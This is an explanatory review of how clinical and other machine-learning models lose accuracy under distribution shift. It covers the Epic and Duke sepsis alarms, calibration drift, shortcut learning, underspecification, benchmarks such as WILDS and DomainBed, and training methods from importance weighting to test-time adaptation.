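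Wong and colleagues kept version 1 running silently on the same patients, with the same definition of sepsis. Its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84, and version 2's was higher at every site. This is good evidence that version 2 is the better product. However, the new figures are not directly comparable with the old 0.63, because version 1 itself reached 0.84 at one site under the new test.

Part of the explanation is probably which patients the new study included. Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system based in Boston, where 68% of the 198,494 encounters were emergency department visits without admission. Most of those patients are easy to rank below someone seriously ill. The AUROC was 0.89 overall, but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. It also depended on the definition of sepsis. With the same model and encounters,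 the AUROC was 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's quality measure.

The evidence doesn't show that local tuning, an obvious remedy for distribution shift, caused the improvement. Epic changed the type of model and the outcome at the same time. It apparently changed the inputs too, since Wong and colleagues list the use of antibiotics as a predictor among the likely faults of version 1 and write that version 2 dealt with earlier concerns about method. Every site had tuned the model, so the researchers could not say how it would perform without tuning.

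Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested Epic's general version without tuning in 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals of the Tufts system near Boston. It reached an AUROC of 0.86, inside the range of the four tuned sites. Much of the gain may therefore have come without tuning, although Tufts had different patients and the researchers chose which scores to count in a different way. When they judged predictions hour by hour instead of taking one score per stay, the average AUROC dropped to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. To settle what tuning contributes, a hospital would have to run tuned and untuned copies side by side on the same patients, which none of these groups did.

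Tuning also depends on labels that are easy to produce. Mass General Brigham was able to train its copy on about 250,000 past encounters because software can work out the Sepsis-3 label from routine records of cultures, antibiotics and organ function. A hospital could not have labeled that many encounters if a specialist had to read each one.

Once the alarm is live, it can influence those labels. Sepsis-3, as these researchers computed it, requires that somebody ordered a culture and antibiotics. If an alarm prompts a doctor to order both, the patient becomes more likely to count as a sepsis case, so the alarm appears correct partly because it affected the doctor's orders. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but point out that sepsis rates at their sites did not change noticeably after the switch, and that version 1 had already been sounding alarms there. The results from Mass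 General Brigham and Tufts are more reassuring, because both ran the model without showing its scores to staff and still got 0.89 and 0.86.

### Sepsis Watch at new hospitals

Some models perform well outside the institution where they were built. Duke University Hospital built Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning alarm, for its emergency department. The review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that Valan and colleagues later tested the model on 205,005 encounters from four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960.

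That is a higher and narrower range than version 2 of the Epic model achieved, but the comparison favors Sepsis Watch because Valan and colleagues looked only at emergency departments, where sepsis seems easier to predict. When Dutta and colleagues scored individual predictions of sepsis within eight hours, the Epic model had an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Still, the Summa result shows that a model can keep a high AUROC in a health system that had no part in building it. The Duke team warned in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (2020) that Sepsis Watch's alarms change what doctors do, and that any retraining will have to account for this.

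### Change over time in one place

A model can get worse after a hospital starts using it, even if the hospital checked it carefully first. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. System A predicted transfers to intensive care, B predicted sepsis, C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and D used scans to estimate the risk of a bad outcome. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds in that time.

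The study tracked AUROC and the calibration slope, which compares the predicted log-odds with the outcomes. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.7 and no other error, about 73% of patients given an 80% risk would have the outcome, as would about 11% of those given a 5% risk.

| System | AUROC: before use → first 6 months → later | Calibration slope: before use → first 6 months → later |
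|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 |
| D | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 |

On average, the calibration slope fell by 0.11 in the first six months and AUROC fell by 0.02. Kopanitsa concludes that calibration deteriorates first. The two measures are on different scales, so comparing the size of the drops doesn't prove this, but the evidence from systems A and B supports the conclusion. In both, the slope had clearly left its starting range while AUROC was still within its own, though only just for A. A hospital watching only AUROC would have seen little wrong with either system. System D does not fit the pattern, because its AUROC had the largest early drop of the four and its slope held up best in the end.

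Dutta and colleagues saw no drift in the Epic model over five and a half months, perhaps because they tracked AUROC and a related measure weekly, but not calibration. The period may also have been too short to show much change in AUROC, since Kopanitsa's systems had lost only 0.01 to 0.03 in their first six months.

Kopanitsa found that worsening calibration was more strongly associated with changes in workflow, such as missing or late inputs, than with changes in the patients. The standardised coefficients for missing inputs ranged from −0.21 to −0.42, where negative values mean that calibration was worse when more data were missing. Those for demographics ranged from −0.03 to −0.06, and each was compatible with zero. In pooled analyses that left out one system at a time, workflow measures explained an extra 21% to 28% of the variation in the calibration slope, compared with 5% to 7% for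 population measures.

Patient mix may still matter in general, since it may not have changed much in this study. The share of System B's patients with sepsis, for example, stayed between 6.4% and 7.0%, so any association would be hard to detect. The study also excluded any system that staff had retrained or given a new threshold, so its results don't show how well actively maintained systems perform.

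An observational study like this can show that performance fell, when it fell and what changed at the same time, but not that missing inputs caused the fall. Something else, such as a new way of documenting care, could have caused both the missing inputs and the bad predictions, so Kopanitsa presents the results as associations. A hospital could test the cause by restoring the missing inputs on only some wards and checking whether calibration recovers only there. The workflow measures are appealing in practice because a hospital can monitor them without waiting for outcomes, which a later section examines.

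### The 91% figure

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, report that models got worse with age in 91% of 128 cases. Each case paired one of four standard methods, from linear regression to a small neural network, with one of 32 datasets. The datasets covered flight delays at 15 airports, prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at four outpatient facilities, and temperature and humidity in Basel. In each of 20,000 simulated deployments, the researchers trained a model on one year of data, tested it on data from a random later time, and divided its error on the later data by its error at the time of training.

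So the 91% does not describe installed systems, and nobody retrained the models as they aged. The paper also gives no cut-off for what counts as degradation, so the figure could include both slight rises in error and collapses. The 128 cases are also far from independent, since 15 airports in one country are affected by the same storms and holidays.

The choice of model strongly affected how accuracy changed over time. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for about a year and then failed badly, while a linear regression trained on the same data stayed accurate throughout. In other cases the error rose and fell with the seasons, and a weather model trained on three months of data had higher error peaks than one trained on a full year.

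Vela and colleagues have results that support the claim that the size of a visible change in the data is a poor guide to how much a particular model will get worse. They also argue that this "aging" is separate from drift in the data, because they had picked datasets without abrupt changes. But if new cases came from the same distribution as the old ones, and independently of them, a model's age could not affect its expected error, so something in the data must have changed, even if a plot of the outcome looked steady.

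### Weather forecasts and broken records

Weather forecasting is a useful case outside medicine because the actual weather is known within days and does not depend on what the forecaster did. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts added an AI model to its regular service in February 2025. Such models learn from decades of past weather, whereas the centre's older system computes forecasts from physical equations. AI models now score better than the older system on many measures in standard benchmarks.

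Record-breaking weather is, by definition, outside what a place has seen before. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) compared the physics-based system with three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The AI models had larger errors than the physics-based system at nearly all forecast lengths. They predicted too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones. Their errors were larger when the weather broke the record by a wider margin.

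Both kinds of system forecast the same events, so the difference can't be due to one having harder weather to predict. It is less clear why the AI models fell short, because they differ from the physics-based system in many ways besides their dependence on past data. They also date from 2022 and 2023, and the study did not include the model that the European centre put into service. The centre has kept its physics-based system running alongside that model.

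## Why can two models with the same test score behave differently on new data?

A test score measures how often a model was right, but not which features of the input it relied on. Two models can reach the same score using different features, and some of those features may stop predicting the outcome on new data. One possible cause is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data but not in deployment. Another is underspecification, in which many different models fit the training data equally well and the one that training produces depends on chance.

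### Shortcut learning

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives an example. If most training photographs of cows show pasture and most of camels show sand, a model may learn to label any animal on green grass a cow. A random test split would not expose the mistake, because most cows in the test set would be on grass too.

A medical model can use the hospital an image came from as a shortcut for predicting disease. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at NIH. The network's AUROC was 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on images from a third institution,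 in Indiana.

A model could get most of the 0.931 from the hospital alone. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gives an AUROC of 0.861, because in nearly three quarters of the pairs of ill and well patients that AUROC compares, the ill patient comes from Mount Sinai and the well one from NIH. A second network, trained to identify the hospital from the image, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two institutions. It detected the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

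The pooled score had overstated how well the pneumonia network could find pneumonia within any one hospital. The network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone, so it did not really get worse in Indiana. Scoring each hospital separately would have shown this before anyone sent the model elsewhere.

To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues built five training sets with the same number of patients from each institution and the same overall pneumonia rate, 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two institutions.

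| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC at the same two institutions | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on the internal test, but none of that gain carried over to Indiana. It is less certain whether the shortcut made the network worse in Indiana, because there were only 39 pneumonia cases there and the confidence intervals around 0.641 and 0.732 overlap.

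A network trained at a single hospital can still learn shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell without error whether a portable X-ray came from a ward or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%), so the network could use location to help predict it. Other shortcuts work at every hospital. For example, chest tubes treat a collapsed lung, so a network that detects the tube will score well but miss patients who have not yet been treated. The first Epic sepsis model had a similar fault because its inputs included antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis.

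### Underspecification

A shortcut such as identifying the hospital raises the test score, so training favours it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a different problem, in which the training data favours neither the good model nor the bad one.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" uses a standard epidemic model to show how different parameter values can fit the same data equally well but give different predictions. The model's two unknowns are the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the first weeks of case counts determine only that difference. Both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, so they fit the early data equally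 well. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and about 4.5% with the second. More early case counts would not show which pair is right, but a study of how long patients stay infectious would.

Neural networks have millions of such unknowns. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier 50 times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values. They then tested all 50 on altered versions of the test images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

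| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The 50 models score almost the same on ordinary images. On pixelated images, their accuracy has a spread of 2.4 points, so one random seed might give 24% and another 15%, and the ordinary score did not reliably predict which seeds would do better. Models with similar accuracy can also differ on individual images. On ObjectNet, the models had nearly the same accuracy, but a typical pair gave different answers for 51% of the images.

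Still, all 50 models lost more than 50 points on pixelated images, and the loss varied by only a few points between seeds. In this experiment, underspecification explains why the models differ from each other but not why they all do badly.

The random seed can also affect how much a model relies on a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are, then checked whether the versions linked professions to gender. All the versions did about equally well on the task, but the correlation between a version's gender associations and actual US employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A model therefore did not need the stereotype to score well.

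Ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease had nearly the same test results, but their AUROCs varied more on a camera type absent from the training data. Two of the ten, when compared closely, had almost identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic with that camera could therefore get well or badly calibrated risk estimates from the same product, depending on the arbitrary random seed used in training.

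### How large the drop is

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of ten datasets for measuring how real distribution shifts affect accuracy. Every example has a tag for its domain, such as the hospital, camera or country it came from. With most of the datasets, developers train a model on some domains and test it on others. With the rest, they test whether a model works for every group in the data, including small ones.

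| Dataset and task | Measure | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17: find tumour tissue at a new hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| iWildCam: name the animal in photographs from new cameras | F1 score, averaged over species | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| FMoW: identify land use in later satellite images | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |

(An F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms, and averaging it over species gives rare animals the same weight as common ones.)

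These gaps can overstate the effect of the shift, because the new domain may simply be harder. Wheat plants, for example, are harder to count where farmers sow them densely, even for a model trained on local images. For FMoW, Koh and colleagues dealt with this by training a second model on a mixture that included recent images and scoring both models on recent images. The 16-point gap is therefore a fair estimate of how much the shift lowers the score. For Camelyon17, the in-distribution figure in the table comes from the training hospitals, so some of the 23-point gap could arise because the new hospital's images are harder to classify.

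Koh and colleagues also deliberately chose datasets with large performance drops for WILDS. They left out several shifts that did little harm, including some between years and product categories in online reviews. WILDS therefore provides little evidence of how often shifts are harmful, though it does show how severe the harm can be.

They found less sign of underspecification than D'Amour and colleagues did. Outside two datasets that score small groups, results from repeated training runs varied by an average of 2.6 points out-of-distribution and 2.0 in-distribution. They suggest that training on many domains, and choosing between models on data from another domain, may have helped.

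### Accuracy on the line

If test scores say so little about the features a model uses, one might expect them to be useless for predicting accuracy elsewhere. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the opposite on many benchmarks. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. The points fell close to a straight line:

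Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

Φ⁻¹, the probit function, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so the distance from 98% to 99% is about the same as from 50% to 60%. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation between models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and tested on a close imitation of it, and for 98.4% of the variation on FMoW. More training data or longer training moved a model along the line but not off it.

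The line predicts which model will do better on the shifted data, but even the better model may do poorly. In most of these cases, every model was clearly less accurate on the shifted data. Someone choosing between two products could compare their test scores, but to know what accuracy to expect, they would also need the line's slope and position. Estimating those requires labelled data from the new place.

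The results from D'Amour's 50 networks are consistent with this. Miller and colleagues compared models whose accuracies differed by tens of points, and a trend over that range can hold even if models that all score 75.9% differ somewhat on new data. The variation is much larger on Camelyon17, where models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation, so the random seed cannot be the whole explanation.

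### When better models do worse

For a few years, many researchers took the linear relationship between accuracy on test data and accuracy on shifted data as a sign that harmful shortcuts were rare in practice. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) disputed this in *Accuracy on the wrong line*. They showed that noisy training data, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to reverse the trend, so that models with better test scores do worse on shifted data.

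Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the benchmarks are at fault. A model that relies on grass to recognise cows will do well on any new dataset in which cows still stand on grass. They worked out the conditions under which a shift exposes such a model, and showed that under those conditions the line, meaning the linear relationship between models' accuracy on the original data and on the shifted data, disappears. Most of the leading datasets they checked still show the line, so by this argument they hardly test for shortcuts. If shortcuts keep working across many real datasets, users have less reason to worry about average accuracy, but a model that relies on them can still fail at a particular hospital.

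*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) analyzes a small theoretical model in which a classifier that has adopted a shortcut fails on new data only if the correlation between the shortcut and the outcome drops below a certain threshold. The classifier does worse than guessing only if the correlation changes sign. To show that a model will fail on new data, one therefore has to know how the shortcut correlates with the outcome in that data, as well as that the model uses the shortcut.

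Averages can hide these failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained 1,800 models to detect whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality, and tested them on 71,433 images from a hospital system outside the training data. Across all these images, the correlation between the models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on the new images was 0.86. The researchers then used an optimisation procedure to search for a large group of images on which the correlation was as negative as possible. They found a group of 55,000, about 77% of the total, with a correlation of −0.60. On those images, models with higher test scores tended to do worse, and the remaining quarter of the images produced the overall upward trend.

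A search designed to find negative correlations will tend to find some, so the result needs checking. The researchers chose the images using one set of models and measured the correlation on others, and the result also held when the two sets had different kinds of architecture. Random groups of images kept the positive trend, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost no trend. These checks make chance an unlikely explanation, but they are less convincing against wrong labels. A better model will disagree with a wrong label more often, which also produces a negative correlation. The correlation of −0.60 measures how consistently the better models did worse, not how much worse they did.

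Such groups vary greatly in size. On PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings and sketches, the largest group with a clear reversal was 6% of the images. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in their preprint that the line is "often" an artefact of averaging, but in the abstract of the published version they wrote that it "can be" one, which fits this evidence better.

MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* advises that a hospital can improve its model by using a group on which the model is found to fail. But finding such a group takes many models and a correct label for every image, so few hospitals could do this themselves. Methods that estimate accuracy without labels can't yet replace this search. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares such methods, reports that they fail on groups with strong shortcuts, although they do reasonably well on others.

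It is less clear how much of this applies to large pretrained models. When Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested vision-language models without training them on the task, the correlations on the selected images were positive (0.62 to 1.00). They warn against taking this as evidence of robustness, because the models' training data may have included both sets of images or neither. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found signs of shortcuts in two small open models of this kind. Extra training on examples with misleading cues improved accuracy on images with other misleading cues but lowered it on ordinary images.

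### Changed inputs or a changed relation

The remedy depends on the kind of shift. Under covariate shift, where only the inputs change, more varied training data should help. Under concept shift, where the right answer for the same input changes, developers need local labels or an extra input that explains the difference.

Training one model on a mixture of old and new data, as Koh and colleagues did for FMoW, is a rough test of whether the right answers conflict between the two. On FMoW and the other WILDS datasets that allowed the comparison, one model could do well in both settings, which suggests little conflict. The test is imperfect because images often contain clues to where they came from, so a model could learn a separate rule for each place.

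Koh and colleagues got different results on two datasets that they left out of WILDS. The first task was to predict where certain proteins bind to DNA, and the same DNA sequence can bind a protein in one type of cell and not in another. No model they trained could handle all the cell types at once, possibly because the inputs did not describe the cells well enough. The second task was to predict from New York police records whether a pedestrian whom officers had stopped was carrying a weapon. Accuracy differed greatly between racial groups and locations, but training specifically on the groups with the lowest accuracy did not help. The records for those groups seem to be noisier. If so, the gap isn't due to distribution shift, and a method for handling shift would not close it.

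Koh and colleagues write that many shifts in medicine are concept shifts, caused by changes in clinical procedures or in the definition of the label. In the pneumonia study, for example, the software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted a case as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two institutions used. The same X-ray could therefore be positive in New York and negative in Indiana, and a network that ignored where an image came from would have to be wrong about one hospital's label. More X-rays would not resolve that disagreement, because the hospitals would first have to agree on what counts as pneumonia.

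## Can training make a model hold up on data unlike its training data?

Training can make a model hold up on unfamiliar data if developers correctly assume how the new data relate to the old, but they usually can't check that assumption without labels from the new setting. Researchers have proposed dozens of training methods, but in tests under equal conditions most did only about as well as ordinary training. Starting from a model already trained on very broad data has a better record.

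### What theory allows

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a model can do in a new domain. Call the domain that supplies the labelled training data the source, S, and the domain where the model will work the target, T. For every model h in a given class, such as all networks of one design:

target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½d(S,T) + λ

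Ordinary training is already designed to make the source error small. The divergence term, ½d(S,T), measures how much the inputs in the two domains differ in ways that affect models of this class. Any two models in the class disagree with each other at some rate in each domain, and ½d is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair. If two models disagree on 2% of images from the old camera and 30% from the new one, ½d is at least 0.28. Measuring disagreement requires no labels, and in practice researchers approximate the divergence by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. A more accurate classifier indicates a larger divergence.

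The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model in the class can reach. It is large when the right answer for the same input differs between the domains, as it did when the hospitals differed on what counts as pneumonia.

If the source error is 5%, the divergence term is 10 points and λ is 4%, the target error is at most 19%, plus an allowance for estimating the divergence from a finite sample. The true error may be much lower, and the bound is often too high to be useful. For example, ½d is almost 1 for any class of models that includes the network that identified an X-ray's hospital more than 99.9% of the time, so the bound allows any error rate.

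A developer without target labels also can't compute λ. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) showed that no algorithm gets around this. In one example, the inputs are points on a line, where the source points are the odd multiples of some tiny number, all labelled 0, and the target points are the even multiples, all labelled 1. The two sets interleave, so they look nearly identical. No point belongs to both, so P(Y|X) never conflicts and the covariate shift assumption holds. Yet a model that learns the source perfectly is wrong about nearly every target point, and this error can't be detected from the unlabelled target points.

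Real data are not this extreme, but the example shows that covariate shift and similar inputs together give no guarantee. The same paper proves that covariate shift and a small λ are not enough either. The bound does give a guarantee if the divergence and λ are both small, but the small λ must be assumed.

For cases where a few target labels are available, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues analyse training that minimises α · (target error) + (1 − α) · (source error). The best α depends on the divergence between the domains and on how many labelled cases each has. In sentiment classification of text, intermediate values of α beat both using either domain alone and weighting every case equally.

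### Changing how much each case counts

Importance weighting assumes covariate shift. It multiplies each training case's error by

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

so that the weighted source data have the same mix of inputs as the target. Suppose a hypothetical model moves from a hospital with mostly young patients to one with mostly old patients:

| | Under 65 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients, old hospital | 80% | 20% |
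| Share of patients, new hospital | 20% | 80% |
| Weight | 0.25 | 4 |
| Model's error rate | 5% | 20% |

The model's error is 8% at the old hospital and 17% at the new one. Weighting the old hospital's cases gives 0.8 × 0.25 × 5% + 0.2 × 4 × 20% = 17%, which matches the error at the new hospital without using any labels from there. When the model is trained on the weighted errors, a mistake on an older patient counts sixteen times as much as one on a younger patient.

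Reweighting reduces precision. By a standard formula, (Σw)²/Σw², 1,000 cases with these weights give about as much precision as 308 unweighted ones. And if the old hospital had treated nobody over 65, no weights could make up for the missing patients. Reweighting is harder with images, because no two are the same and developers have to estimate the ratio from a model of the inputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* describes pairs of tasks that look the same in the available data, where reweighting greatly improves the result in one and greatly worsens it in the other.

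Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) requires less knowledge of the target. Developers divide the training data into groups, such as hospitals or combinations of animal and background, and minimise the error of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over h: max over groups g of error_g(h)

*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives a toy example of how group DRO differs from ordinary training. One model is wrong 30% of the time in every domain. Another is never wrong in half the domains and wrong 50% of the time in the rest. Ordinary training picks the second model because its average error is only 25%, while group DRO picks the first because its worst-domain error is lower. Group DRO assumes that the target data will be a mixture of the training groups. A model's error on any such mixture can't exceed its error on the worst group, but it could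 be higher at a hospital unlike any of them.

A large network can get every training case right, which leaves no errors in any group for reweighting to reduce. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) reports that group DRO failed for this reason until the network was kept from fitting the training data so closely, either by stopping training early or by penalising large weights more heavily. Accuracy in the worst group then rose by 10 to 40 points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

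### Looking for features that stay reliable

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), introduced by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, assumes that some features have the same relation to the outcome in every domain, including the target. The method splits a model into a part Φ that extracts features and a classifier w that uses them. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) restates the aim:

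minimise over Φ and w: the sum over training domains e of error_e(w∘Φ)
subject to: in every domain e, no other classifier does better than w on the features Φ

Suppose 95% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, but only 60% in another's. The best use of grass as a clue then differs between the countries, so a classifier that relies on grass can't be the best possible in both, while one that relies on the animal's shape can. Requiring a classifier to be the best possible in every training domain therefore rules out relying on grass, but it wouldn't if grass predicted cows equally well in all of them.

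According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), the main guarantee for invariant risk minimization (IRM) covers linear models, and only when the training domains are diverse enough. The exact problem is generally infeasible to solve, so developers use an approximation. The usual test is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour correlates with the label in two domains and the correlation is reversed in a third. In a comparison in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022), IRM classified 21.5% of the digits correctly in the third domain, and ordinary training 21.1%. Both results are worse than guessing between the two labels, so the models were still relying on colour.

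Last-layer retraining assumes that ordinary training has already learned the right features but given them the wrong weights. Developers train a network in the usual way, freeze everything except its last layer, and retrain that layer on a small set in which the shortcut is useless, for example one with as many cows on sand as on grass. A small set can be enough because the last layer has few adjustable numbers. In ResNet-50, a common image network with about 25 million of them, a last layer for two classes has only about 4,000. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) concluded in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that this retraining is enough to make a model robust to such shortcuts.

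Developers can balance a dataset against a shortcut only if they know what the shortcut is. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) belongs to a line of work that tries to do without group labels that mark the shortcut. Retraining the last layer also can't supply a feature that the network never learned.

### Adapting on the spot

Test-time adaptation changes the model while it is in use, from the unlabelled inputs it receives. The best-known method is Tent, by Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*. Many image networks rescale their internal signals at each layer, using means and variances stored during training. For each new batch of images, Tent does the following:

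1. It replaces the stored means and variances with those of the new batch.
2. It makes its predictions and computes their entropy, −Σ p log p, which is high when the model is unsure. For two classes, a 50/50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and a 95/5 prediction 0.20.
3. It adjusts the scale and offset of each signal, less than 1% of the model's parameters, in the direction that lowers the entropy. The change takes effect from the next batch.

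Tent relies on the assumption that confident predictions are mostly right, so that making the model more confident also makes it more accurate. On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial blur, noise and similar damage, Tent had an error of 44.0%, against 49.9% for step 1 alone. The assumption can fail when the model starts out mostly wrong. For a model trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographs of house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

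Most of Tent's benefit comes from its first step, replacing the means and variances. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested 15 kinds of image damage at five levels of severity. Tent improved accuracy by 13.3 points on average, and the first step alone improved it by 12.2. At the worst severity, Tent raised accuracy from 56% to 81%. Each method they tested also did harm in six or seven of the 75 conditions, nearly all with slight damage where the original model was already at least 90% accurate.

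Low entropy is a poor sign that adaptation has worked. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) reports two runs of another entropy-based method that differed only in the random seed. The run with lower final entropy (0.241 versus 0.247) was less accurate (34.6% versus 45.1%). This is the underspecification problem again, this time after deployment.

Choosing the settings is also hard without labels. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and Trzciński, 2024) found that the only methods that worked consistently used some supervision, either a few labelled test cases or the pretraining data. Slow adaptation is another problem. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) reports 240 tests in which slow predictions lost some or all of their value or the time for adapting was limited. The adaptation method that usually won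 without time limits lost 211 of them. If adapting makes a system miss half its inputs, it has to double the accuracy on the rest to match the system's overall accuracy without adaptation.

The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) notes that the evidence comes mainly from artificial damage of this kind, and that most evaluations cover tens of shifts at most. Some results do cover natural shifts. In *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation For Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts*, Turnbull, Grover and colleagues (2026) moved models between collections of faces that differed in who was photographed and how people labelled the expressions. They report gains of up to 11.34%, but the best method depended on how much the collections differed and which was noisier, so a user would have to know both in advance to choose well.

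### The test that changed opinion

By 2020, researchers had published many methods for domain generalisation, which means training a model on several domains so that it does well on one it hasn't seen. Their results were hard to compare because the papers used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had both worked on IRM, one of the methods tested.

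DomainBed's first version had seven image datasets, each with several domains. The four domains of PACS, for example, are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The researchers hid one domain at a time, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. They compared eight special methods with ordinary training on the pooled data (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM). They tried 20 random choices of settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

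A developer has to choose settings without seeing data from the target domain, so the main comparison used the settings with the highest accuracy on held-back data from the training domains. A second comparison used settings chosen with data from the hidden target domain. This shows what a method might achieve with perfect tuning, but it isn't a fair test of the method.

| Method | All seven datasets: fair tuning | All seven datasets: tuned on target | Colored MNIST: fair tuning | Colored MNIST: tuned on target |
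|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 67.0% | 68.9% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 69.1% | 51.7% | 57.6% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 69.2% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 68.4% | 52.0% | 61.2% |

CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features across domains, had the best average under fair tuning, 0.2 points above ordinary training. On the four standard datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training with published results, it beat the best published averages. They suspect that earlier papers compared new methods with a weak version of ordinary training, and they credit their own result to a larger network, more variation in the training images and careful tuning.

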